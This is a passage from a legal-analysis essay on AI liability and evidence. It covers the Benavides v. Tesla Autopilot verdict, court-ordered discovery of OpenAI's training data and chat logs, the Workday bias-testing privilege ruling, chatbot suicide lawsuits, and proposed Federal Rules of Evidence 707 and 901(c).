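In June 2025 Bloom dismissed two of the four claims. She dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence that the car differed from Tesla's intended design, and the negligent misrepresentation claim because Tesla did not owe bystanders the kind of duty it required. The design defect and failure-to-warn claims went to trial. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), the failure-to-warn claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks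 in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen.

The plaintiffs had three criticisms of the design. The first was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed McGee to turn it on anywhere it could follow the lane. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not respond. Cadillac already used maps to confine the driver-assistance system in its CT6 to approved roads, a method known as geofencing.

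Tesla answered that the CT6, unlike Autopilot, let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and that more than seventy other models with driver assistance had no geofencing. Autopilot followed lane markings instead of maps. Tesla also argued that a geofence would have kept the safety features from people who used them properly.

The second criticism was about how the car checked that the driver was paying attention, which it did by detecting slight turns of the steering wheel by the driver's hands. If a driver ignored its warnings, Autopilot locked him out, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in about three months. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and turn Autopilot on again. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla had recorded all of this but had not significantly restricted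 his use of Autopilot.

Tesla replied that only four car models on sale at the time used a camera to monitor drivers, and that McGee's hands had been on the wheel for at least the last twenty seconds. The second point also helps the plaintiffs, because the car detected his hands on the wheel while he was looking for his phone on the floor.

The third criticism was that the car should have warned McGee or braked. The plaintiffs said its radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. A car going 62 miles an hour covers that distance in just under four seconds, and hard braking on a dry road would stop it in roughly 160 feet, so there was room to stop.

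But a car that brakes for every object beside the road would brake constantly for no reason and might be hit from behind. Tesla said that in 2019 all emergency braking systems were designed to respond only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. It said the detections came from "shadow mode", software that ran in the background to collect data for future features and could not steer or brake. The lack of emergency braking was the plaintiffs' weakest criticism of the design, and their other main expert, Alan Moore, conceded before trial that he had never firmly concluded that the emergency brake should have come on.

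### How Tesla sold the system

The marketing mattered to what an ordinary buyer would expect, to whether Tesla's warnings were adequate, and to punitive damages, though it was not in itself a design defect. Tesla had said in a promotional video that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that within about a year human intervention would make the car less safe. NHTSA, the car safety regulator, later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading.

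Bloom allowed statements about what Autopilot could do and excluded those clearly about the future, though Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers ignored the distinction. Little evidence linked any of this to McGee. Nothing showed that he had seen the video or heard Musk, and he didn't think Musk had influenced his purchase. He did say that he had probably watched videos online, including one of people driving Teslas hands-free.

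Evidence about drivers in general was also limited. In a German survey Tesla had commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. Cummings acknowledged that she had no data showing that the name had confused drivers. WSHB, a law firm that wrote about the case for defence lawyers, nevertheless thought the marketing evidence was a major reason for the size of the punitive award.

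### Was the trained network on trial?

The plaintiffs' case was mostly about where a driver could turn on Autopilot and how the car checked that the driver was paying attention, and very little of it concerned the neural networks. These design choices were ordinary engineering decisions. Lawyers could prove them from the manual, the logs and the engineers' testimony, much as they would for a machine with no trained parts.

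The plaintiffs' criticism of the braking was also that the car had detected the stop sign and the Tahoe and should have acted. If the cameras had missed the Tahoe, the plaintiffs would have had to show that Tesla had trained the network badly or tested it too little, which would have required the weights, the training data or a great deal of testing. They did not need any of this because the snapshot recorded what the car had detected that night.

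No reported ruling in an Autopilot case appears to have granted or refused experts access to the networks' weights or training data, so it is unclear how a court would handle such a request. Tesla's newer versions of Full Self-Driving, a more capable system than the one in McGee's car, use a trained network to choose the steering and braking as well. If one of these versions hits a parked car, the plaintiffs may have no separate written rule for braking to criticise, but they could still argue about where the driver could use the system and how the car monitored him.

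### The verdict

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). On 1 August 2025 the jury found for the plaintiffs, assigning 67 per cent of the blame to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla.

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Tesla had to pay a third of that, $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. It also had to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which McGee's share of the blame did not reduce, for a total of about $243 million. The jurors may well have been angry, since they put Angulo's losses at $70 million when his lawyers had asked for $54 million.

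The verdict does not show which of the three criticisms the jurors accepted. Tesla argued that this entitled it to a new trial if even one of the plaintiffs' theories was unsupported by the evidence.

### Tesla's case against the verdict

Tesla's best argument was about causation. McGee was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, on a road he had driven dozens of times. Moore agreed that McGee could have been distracted and crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Cummings said she could not know whether McGee would have handled his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable, but in her opinion he felt free to reach for it because he thought the car would make up for his inattention.

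That opinion is plausible, and the 23 strikeouts and McGee's testimony that he expected the car to avoid a parked vehicle support it. But it is an inference about one man's state of mind, not the result of an experiment. The jury gave Tesla only a third of the blame, which is consistent with accepting that Autopilot had encouraged McGee while holding him mainly responsible. A jury that gave more weight to his pressing the accelerator could reasonably have cleared the company.

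Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It had tested that year's best-rated models and found that none would have stopped at McGee's speed, and the plaintiffs did not name one that would. This is a strong reply to the criticism about braking, but it does not apply to the other two criticisms, that McGee should not have been able to use Autopilot on that road or to keep turning it back on after repeated lockouts. Cadillac's geofencing and the four models with driver-facing cameras show that both restrictions were technically possible. Tesla could still argue, with some force, that a design shared by almost the whole industry was reasonable.

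Bloom upheld the verdict in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had offered no new arguments, according to Jenkins (2026), in *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and several groups filed briefs supporting it on 9 July. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business associations, argued that the verdict would act as an "innovation tax", because a carmaker that adds one safety feature would become liable for leaving out others and might decide to add none. The concern is reasonable, but it applies better to the braking theory than to the other two, since geofencing and better monitoring would have limited the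 use of a feature that Tesla had chosen to sell.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its courts compare to manslaughter. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), about another fatal Autopilot crash in 2019, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages and called the technology state of the art. A federal court applying Florida law has to give weight to that decision. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argued that the two cases were materially similar and that a company that follows industry standards cannot be guilty of reckless disregard for life. The plaintiffs' best evidence against that argument is the safety board's recommendation, the sales claims and the record of McGee's strikeouts, taken together.

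Tesla's supporters say a Florida statute caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. If the court counts only the $42.6 million in compensatory damages that Tesla has to pay, the cap is about $128 million and the total award falls to about $170 million. If it counts the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million and the award stands. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to use the lower cap if it did not throw out the verdict.

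As of early December 2026, the Eleventh Circuit was not known to have ruled. A Florida Senate bill that would have limited both liability and punitive damages for companies that make systems like Autopilot died in committee in March, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

### Other trials and settlements

Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in California in 2023. The driver had been drinking, and the jury found Tesla not to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides* was the first such trial in which the victims were bystanders. They had not chosen to use the system, accepted any warnings or done anything wrong, so Tesla could blame only McGee, who had already settled.

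Since the Florida verdict, Tesla has settled cases that might have tested its systems before another jury. The most important was *Mendoza v. Tesla*. At about four in the morning on 18 February 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez was driving a Model S at about 70 miles an hour on a California motorway, with Autopilot on, when the car hit a fire engine parked across the lane to protect the scene of an earlier accident. He died, and his brother Caleb was badly injured.

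The fire engine was in the car's path, so Tesla could not have argued, as it did about the Tahoe, that the obstacle was off the road. In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria let the family pursue a claim that was absent from *Benavides*, fraudulent misrepresentation over the name "Autopilot" and Musk's public statements, but he dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed facts. The parties reached a confidential settlement before a jury could hear the case, and news of it became public in early September 2026, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

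The same report mentions a June 2026 settlement over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving. There appears to have been no verdict in a fatal Autopilot or Full Self-Driving case since *Benavides*.

Outside of cases about cars, no court appears to have decided a claim for an injury caused by a robot acting on a learned policy. The surgical robot in *Mracek* moved only as a surgeon directed it.

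## What AI companies have been ordered to disclose, 2023–2026

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* made their case against Tesla without looking inside its neural networks. People suing other AI developers have asked judges to order more disclosure, most extensively in copyright cases. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on large language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next). It accused OpenAI of copying its articles to train the models and of letting ChatGPT reproduce them for users. Other newspapers and several groups of authors filed similar suits. A federal court in New York is handling many of these cases together, with Judge Sidney Stein presiding and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruling on disputes over evidence.

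The plaintiffs have to prove what went into a trained system and what came out of it, and the company holds most of the records of both. An injured person would have much the same problem, though nobody was injured in these cases.

### Training data and source code

Training data are used to set a model's weights. In a copyright case they are also what the company allegedly copied, so OpenAI could hardly argue that they were irrelevant. It wanted to keep them secret and secure. In a California case, the writers Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay agreed with OpenAI that their representatives could view the data in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet connection. According to Futurism, OpenAI had never let an outside party see its training data before.

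The California court later went further and ordered OpenAI to produce a dataset called English Colang in full and in its original format. An expert can search the full dataset for every book a plaintiff owns, while a sample would give only an estimate. The court let OpenAI keep details such as the dataset's size under seal and told the parties to file a plan for protecting it from hackers, according to the law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

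In the Times case, the court let the plaintiffs inspect ChatGPT's source code, again only in a secure room. The parties then agreed to use the same source-code terms in related suits (Southern District of New York, *Stipulated order regarding protective order in NYT and newspapers cases*, 2025). Defendants who wanted to see TrueAllele's code, by contrast, had to negotiate terms case by case.

In the California case, OpenAI offered to produce relevant source code and to search for documents on how it selects and uses training data and how it tries to avoid copyright infringement. The magistrate judge said a request for more was premature, according to *Mag Judge Illson denial of plaintiffs discovery motions* (2025). An expert can review such code much as others reviewed the Alcotest's. The code may show which filters OpenAI applied to the text it collected, but not whether the trained model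 will reproduce a particular article.

The plaintiffs also wanted to know what OpenAI's staff had been thinking, and in October 2025 Wang ordered the company to hand over messages and emails about training, its plans to acquire more books, and its deletion of material from Library Genesis, an online library of pirated books. She rejected most of OpenAI's claims that the documents were confidential legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

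### The order to keep every chat

The news organisations needed ChatGPT's output logs, the stored record of users' conversations, to prove that it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they told Wang that OpenAI was deleting some of the logs and asked her to stop the deletions. She refused to order OpenAI to preserve all the logs, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. In response, OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

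By May 2025, OpenAI had still not told Judge Wang whether it would take such steps, and the plaintiffs had given her evidence that the volume of deleted chats was significant. In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), she ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected in June in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), calling the order sweeping and unprecedented and saying it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people.

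Stein upheld the order later that month. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That is weak support for keeping the deleted chats of so many people, most of whom presumably had other reasons for deleting them. But the order only required OpenAI to keep the chats, not to show them to anyone, and if Stein had lifted it, nobody could have recovered the deleted chats later.

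In *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, the Southern District of New York also ordered OpenAI to draw two simple random samples from the chats it had set aside, limited to American users of the Free, Plus and Pro versions over one month in spring 2025. An expert could test the guess that people delete infringing chats by comparing samples like these with ordinary chats.

The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. From then on it had to save only the chats of accounts linked to a list of websites identified by the news organisations, most of them small news sites. A narrower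 order like this in May would have spared most users, but the plaintiffs might not have known then which accounts to name.

### Twenty million conversations

In November 2025 OpenAI objected to an order from Wang to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million chats. OpenAI said in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the plaintiffs had conceded that more than 99.99 per cent of the chats had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's outputs, which would leave fewer than 2,000 that did. OpenAI offered to search for the relevant chats itself and hand over only those.

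Wang rejected the offer because chats that do not reproduce an article can still be relevant to fair use, the American defence that permits some copying without permission. Whether copying is fair depends partly on its purpose and on whether the result competes with the original. Chats in which people ask for a summary of the news instead of reading it may therefore help the newspapers, and chats about recipes or spreadsheets may help OpenAI. The search would also have let OpenAI decide which chats counted, and Tesla's missing crash data had shown that a company can search its own records in good faith and still miss a file.

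Stein upheld Wang's decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had compared its users to people whose phone calls were wiretapped. Stein answered that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, so their privacy interest was weaker. He thought three safeguards were sufficient, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen: the court had cut the sample from billions of chats to 20 million, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and the protective order limited who could see the chats.

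His comparison with wiretapping is fair, but it understates how much people tell a chatbot. Someone who describes a divorce or an illness at length may be recognisable even after a program has removed names and addresses. The protective order matters more than the removal of names, because it binds everyone who reads the chats. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied with the order to hand over the chats. Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the same 20 million chats to the authors suing as a class, according to a second OpenAI *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed in December.

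In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Chats recorded after the filter was installed would understate how often the model copied without it.

The same order granted access to portions of a journal kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), a post on the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes Judge Wang's criticism of a witness OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf. She found that he had not prepared properly and that his answers had "frustrated the fair examination of OpenAI". A company has to prepare such a witness to testify to what the company knows, and with software this complex,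 that testimony may be the only way an outsider learns what a log contains.

In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI. The New York Times' *Motion for Sanctions* (2026) asked the court to find that the logs contain substantial copying, or would have if OpenAI had produced them properly, and to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise. It also proposed telling the jury that OpenAI had deleted billions of logs. Under the federal rule the motion cites, a court can instruct a jury to presume that lost data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of the data.

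### What the logs showed

OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked Judge Stein in September 2026 to decide central questions without a trial. OpenAI reported finding 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million chats, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. If the sample is representative and the count is right, that is 1.2 per million chats, so a single user would almost never see one, but a billion chats would contain about 1,200. The count depends on what OpenAI treated as a reproduction, and it would not include close paraphrases.

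The publishers stressed a different number, the 10.8 million articles they say OpenAI took. That figure concerns training, so it does not depend on whether ChatGPT ever repeated a sentence of the Times. Outsiders cannot check much of either argument because much of the evidence is blacked out in the public filings. In March 2026, Stein moved the deadline for the last briefs to 6 November and had not yet set a hearing date, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

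### A hiring program and its privileged tests

Derek Mobley and other job applicants are suing Workday, a company whose software helps employers manage hiring. They say its AI screening tools are more likely to reject applicants who are Black, disabled or over forty. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job. Workday added others in 2024 when it bought the company HiredScore.

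The applicants first needed to know which employers had used the tools, and the federal court in northern California ordered Workday to name them, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. The applicants then asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests and the records of people who had applied to its customers, to show how the tools treated different groups. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied both requests on 29 May 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

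Workday's lawyers had chosen the data for the bias tests, and the company said the purpose was to obtain legal advice. Beeler therefore held that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, covered the test data. She also ruled that Workday did not give up the privilege by saying in a public "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias.

Beeler held that Workday did not control the applicants' records. CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes Workday's standard contract, under which each customer owns its data. But some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to get the records from Workday, and Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve this together.

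Beeler did order Workday to produce documents about its own staff. These were its EEO-1s, which are yearly reports to the government on the number of employees by race, sex and type of job, and its records for the Labor Department office that monitors discrimination by federal contractors. Workday uses the AI tools it sells, so she thought these documents could show what it knew about possible disparities. They are a poor substitute for what she refused to order, because they cover a single employer and reflect managers' decisions as well as the software's output.

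The plaintiffs could measure a disparity without the model's weights. Suppose an employer's tool passes 2,000 of 10,000 younger applicants and 1,000 of 10,000 applicants over forty. The older group's pass rate is half the younger group's, which an expert can calculate from the applicants' ages and the tool's decisions. The expert would then have to check whether the groups were equally qualified, which takes more data about the applicants. Workday's tests may already cover both points.

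Privilege encourages companies to look for problems, since they might prefer not to test if they had to hand every result to their opponents. Maatman and his colleagues, who write for employers, therefore advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests. But a developer that follows this advice can advertise that it tests while withholding the results. Unlike Workday, the makers of DNA software had to rely on their validation studies to get their evidence admitted, so they had strong reason to publish them.

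### Chatbots and suicide

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, after the suicide of her teenage son, Sewell Setzer III. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its app as a service that produced ideas and expression. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to continue, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations.

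That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because its design affects users almost entirely through what it writes. Conway did not have to test the distinction against evidence, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered the chats or the company's records.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They made seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI*, including design defect, failure to warn and negligence. They said ChatGPT had isolated Adam from his family, and that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious his conversations were but had not ended them. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the case would examine whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous version to market.

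OpenAI answered in November that Adam had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company said a full reading of the chats showed that the chatbot had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Those referrals could be a serious effort or a small fraction of a very long conversation, and a jury would need to see the messages between them to judge which.

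Both sides therefore rely on the same log, which is far more complete than anything the Oklahoma jury had about the Camry. The log does not record what OpenAI's monitoring software flagged, who saw the flags, or what safety tests the company ran before release. The family's claim that OpenAI knew of the danger depends on those facts, which are in the company's internal records.

No verdict in these cases appears to have been reported. In January 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' suit with twelve others so that one court could handle shared questions, including what OpenAI must disclose (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By December, 33 such suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The litigation could last for years (Swift,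 *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). A related suit over a murder-suicide is proceeding separately in federal court, so two judges may rule on access to evidence about the same model.

Schulman, like Conway, will have to consider whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. If so, strict product liability, under which a maker's care is no defence, would not apply. The families could still claim negligence, but they would have to prove what OpenAI knew and failed to do, so its internal documents and safety tests would matter more.

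### Weights and experiments

No reported order in the Times, Workday or ChatGPT injury cases appears to require a developer to hand over a model's weights or let an expert run experiments on a preserved copy. The parties may have agreed to such access privately or under seal.

Secrecy does not seem to explain why some requests for disclosure failed. Judges let plaintiffs see OpenAI's training data and source code despite its commercial secrets, which they protected with locked rooms and sealed filings. Privacy objections did not keep the chats out either. The objections that succeeded came from Workday, which argued that its lawyers had run the tests and that its customers owned the data. Courts had often let Cybergenetics keep TrueAllele's code from people accused of serious crimes on grounds of secrecy, but the same argument helped OpenAI much less against newspapers and novelists. Civil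 discovery is broader than criminal discovery, and the newspapers could afford to keep asking.

A likelier reason is that the plaintiffs have not needed weights. A newspaper can prove copying from a dataset and a log, and a family can argue from chats and emails that a company released a chatbot too soon. Anyone can test a public chatbot without a court order by typing questions into it, but only the version currently available. The Times needed 88 million old logs partly because nobody outside OpenAI could test ChatGPT as it was before the filter.

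Families suing over a death will have the same difficulty once OpenAI has replaced the model involved. Its logs show what the model wrote to one person, but an expert would have to run the model again to test whether a different safety setting would have changed the replies. A party that expects a lawsuit must generally keep relevant evidence, but no judge in these cases appears to have ruled on whether that includes a retired model. Keeping one would be much less of a burden than following Wang's order to save deleted chats. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk, and it contains no log of anyone's conversations. OpenAI would also have to keep the instructions, filters and software that ran with the model, or the copy might not behave as the original did.

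## New rules on AI evidence and liability, 2024–2026

The judges in the OpenAI and Workday cases applied discovery rules that predate the technology. Since 2024, rule-makers have worked on two other questions: when a court may rely on an AI system's output, and who must pay when an AI system injures someone. American judges have drafted a rule on evidence but have not adopted it. The European Union has passed a law on liability for injuries, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

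### Output without an expert

Suppose a police officer runs a still from a security camera through a face recognition program, and the program identifies the defendant. If a human examiner had compared the faces, the judge would have to find her method reliable under Rule 702 before the jury could hear her testimony. But the officer is not an expert and offers no opinion of his own, so he can only report the program's result.

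Rule 702 governs testimony by expert witnesses, so it doesn't clearly apply to the officer's printout. It does apply when an expert relies on software, as Mark Perlin did when he testified about TrueAllele. A party can even authenticate the printout without the officer, because Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify it in writing.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, began studying AI in 2023. It thought an amendment to Rule 702 itself would be awkward, since that rule had only just changed and applies to every kind of expert. It proposed a new Rule 707 instead. As Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains, the aim was to stop a party from avoiding the reliability test simply by leaving the expert at home. (Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee.)

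The proposal became public in August 2025, and the committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 wanted revisions, and 27 opposed it. The committee then worked from a redraft with several changes.

| | Published text, August 2025 | Redraft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" output that would need to meet Rule 702 if a witness gave it | The same, but only if the output is a product of "artificial intelligence" |
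| Definition | None | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set |
| Reliability test | Refers to Rule 702's four requirements | Writes out the same four requirements |
| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed "in exceptional circumstances" |
| Notice to the other side | Discussed only in the committee's note | A condition of admission |
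| Exemption | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts a judge can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps |

The expert requirement is the most important change. The committee considered three versions. One always required an expert to satisfy the judge, and another also required an expert at trial, where the other side could cross-examine. Members preferred the middle version in the table, under which the expert explains to the judge how the system reliably produced its output. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised on the rule from the start, noted that a party might "provide" an expert through a written statement. The jury could then see the output without hearing from a witness who could be questioned about it. The draft note suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume that something is reliable because a machine produced it.

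### How a judge would apply the redraft to a trained system

The draft note lists factors for judges to consider, and several would have mattered in the DNA cases. One is whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, which Minnesota's prosecutors failed to show for the pistol in the *Porter* case. Others are whether the training data represent the people involved, whether someone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The last factor would favour a developer that preserves its model and can run it again.

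The committee also wrote that when nobody can explain a system's reasoning, the judge should usually find that the party offering its output has not shown the method to be reliable. It attributed the difficulty of explaining such systems to machines that have "developed the ability to program itself", which describes training poorly because engineers design the process.

Taken alone, this passage would exclude the output of almost any large neural network. But the committee added that an expert could overcome the problem by describing how the system was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. In practice, admission would depend on the validation studies, much as it did for STRmix and TrueAllele. That is sensible for a face recognition program, which can be tested on thousands of faces whose identities are known. It works less well for a system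 that makes a one-off judgment, such as a reconstruction of how an accident happened, because there may be no similar cases with known answers.

### Too broad, too early or too weak

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that a computer printout is machine-generated evidence. Others could not tell what counted as a "simple scientific instrument." The redraft drops both phrases, but its new definition comes from a 2020 statute on AI research and is not much narrower. Read literally, it covers the Camry's throttle program, which made decisions about a valve for an objective that Toyota's engineers had set. The rule would still apply only where the output resembles expert testimony, and that condition excludes more printouts and emails than the definition does.

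The Justice Department opposed the rule throughout. In June 2025 it cast the only vote against publishing the draft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). Elizabeth Shapiro, its representative, told the committee in May 2026 that litigants were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that judges could already require an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. She worried that the rule would cover technologies that courts routinely accept, because many of them now combine AI with ordinary software.

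Public defenders disagreed about the timing, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association. Nicole Owens, the federal defender for Idaho, said her colleagues were already seeing such evidence and gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that copies the contents of phones. A plain copy may not need an expert, but an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers who is close to whom does an analyst's job. Roth added that a judge can currently admit that analysis through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

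The defenders have the stronger argument. A defendant who doesn't know that a conclusion came from a trained system is unlikely to challenge it, so a shortage of reported disputes is weak evidence that the problem is rare. The notice requirement would help with this. Its drawback is that defendants would also have to give notice, sometimes before they know what evidence they will need, and Roth suggested an exception for good cause.

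Another group of critics thought the rule too weak. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argued that the text would encourage unreliable evidence. The worry is that lawyers will read a rule setting conditions for AI output without an expert as permission to offer it. The redraft meets much of this objection by presuming that an expert is necessary, and the draft note says that a party without one will ordinarily find the standards "impossible to meet".

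Some wanted a standalone rule. A comment quoted in testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) called for one "custom-made for its purpose", because Rule 702 uses the vocabulary of human witnesses. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, replied that AI evidence would then face one standard when an expert presented it and another when no expert did. His objection is sound, but it does not show that Rule 702's wording suits a machine. A judge can ask a human expert why she rejected another explanation, but a trained classifier cannot usefully answer that question.

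### Hearsay and a Canadian alternative

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed treating such output as hearsay instead. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that it is true. The federal rules exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because the opponent cannot cross-examine whoever made it. Machine output currently falls outside the ban because the rules define a statement as something a person asserts.

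If courts treated AI output as hearsay, judges would exclude it unless it fitted an exception, whereas under Rule 707 they admit it once the party offering it proves that it is reliable. Rule 703 would still let experts rely on the output if others in their field reasonably rely on that kind of hearsay, but they generally could not just pass it on to the jury. The party would therefore need a human expert willing to defend a conclusion.

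The committee thought the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Wakefield* when it held that source code was not a witness. But the impossibility of cross-examination could also be a reason to exclude the output. The exceptions to the hearsay rule are a greater problem, because lawmakers wrote them for situations in which people tend to be truthful or careful, which has little to do with whether a program is accurate. For instance, the exception for routine business records might admit the output of an AI system that a company uses every day, however often it is wrong.

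Under Ontario's draft rules for civil cases, a party that offers evidence it acknowledges to be AI-generated would have to identify the software and the data behind it, and show that the results are valid and reliable. Unlike Rule 707, the draft would not require judges to decide whether a human giving the same evidence would count as an expert. It would also require information about training data in the rule itself, which Rule 707 leaves to the committee's note. But a company may not be able to describe the training data of a model it licenses, so a strict judge could exclude much of what businesses now produce with commercial AI tools.

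### The rule stalls

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send the redraft out for another round of comment. Judge James Dever, who chairs the body above it, suggested hearing first from technical experts and practising lawyers. Members unanimously agreed to hear from them at the autumn meeting.

Furman told the May meeting that a draft published in summer 2026 could not take effect before December 2028, so delaying publication by a year would push the earliest date to December 2029. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) therefore put the rule more than three years away at the earliest.

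The autumn meeting also discussed a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which are fabricated images, recordings or documents that look genuine. Under the draft, a party who calls an item fake has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree that it is. The other side must then prove that the item is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. Shapiro asked how anyone could produce that initial evidence if fakes are undetectable. Capra answered that there may be other signs of a fake, such as the device a file came from. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied had faced a deepfake challenge.

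Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes the October 2026 symposium as a chance to decide whether Rule 707 or Rule 901(c) is necessary and, if so, how to write it. That month OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make it harder for courts to tell whether evidence is genuine, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The warning supports the case for Rule 901(c) but adds little to the case for Rule 707, which concerns openly acknowledged AI output.

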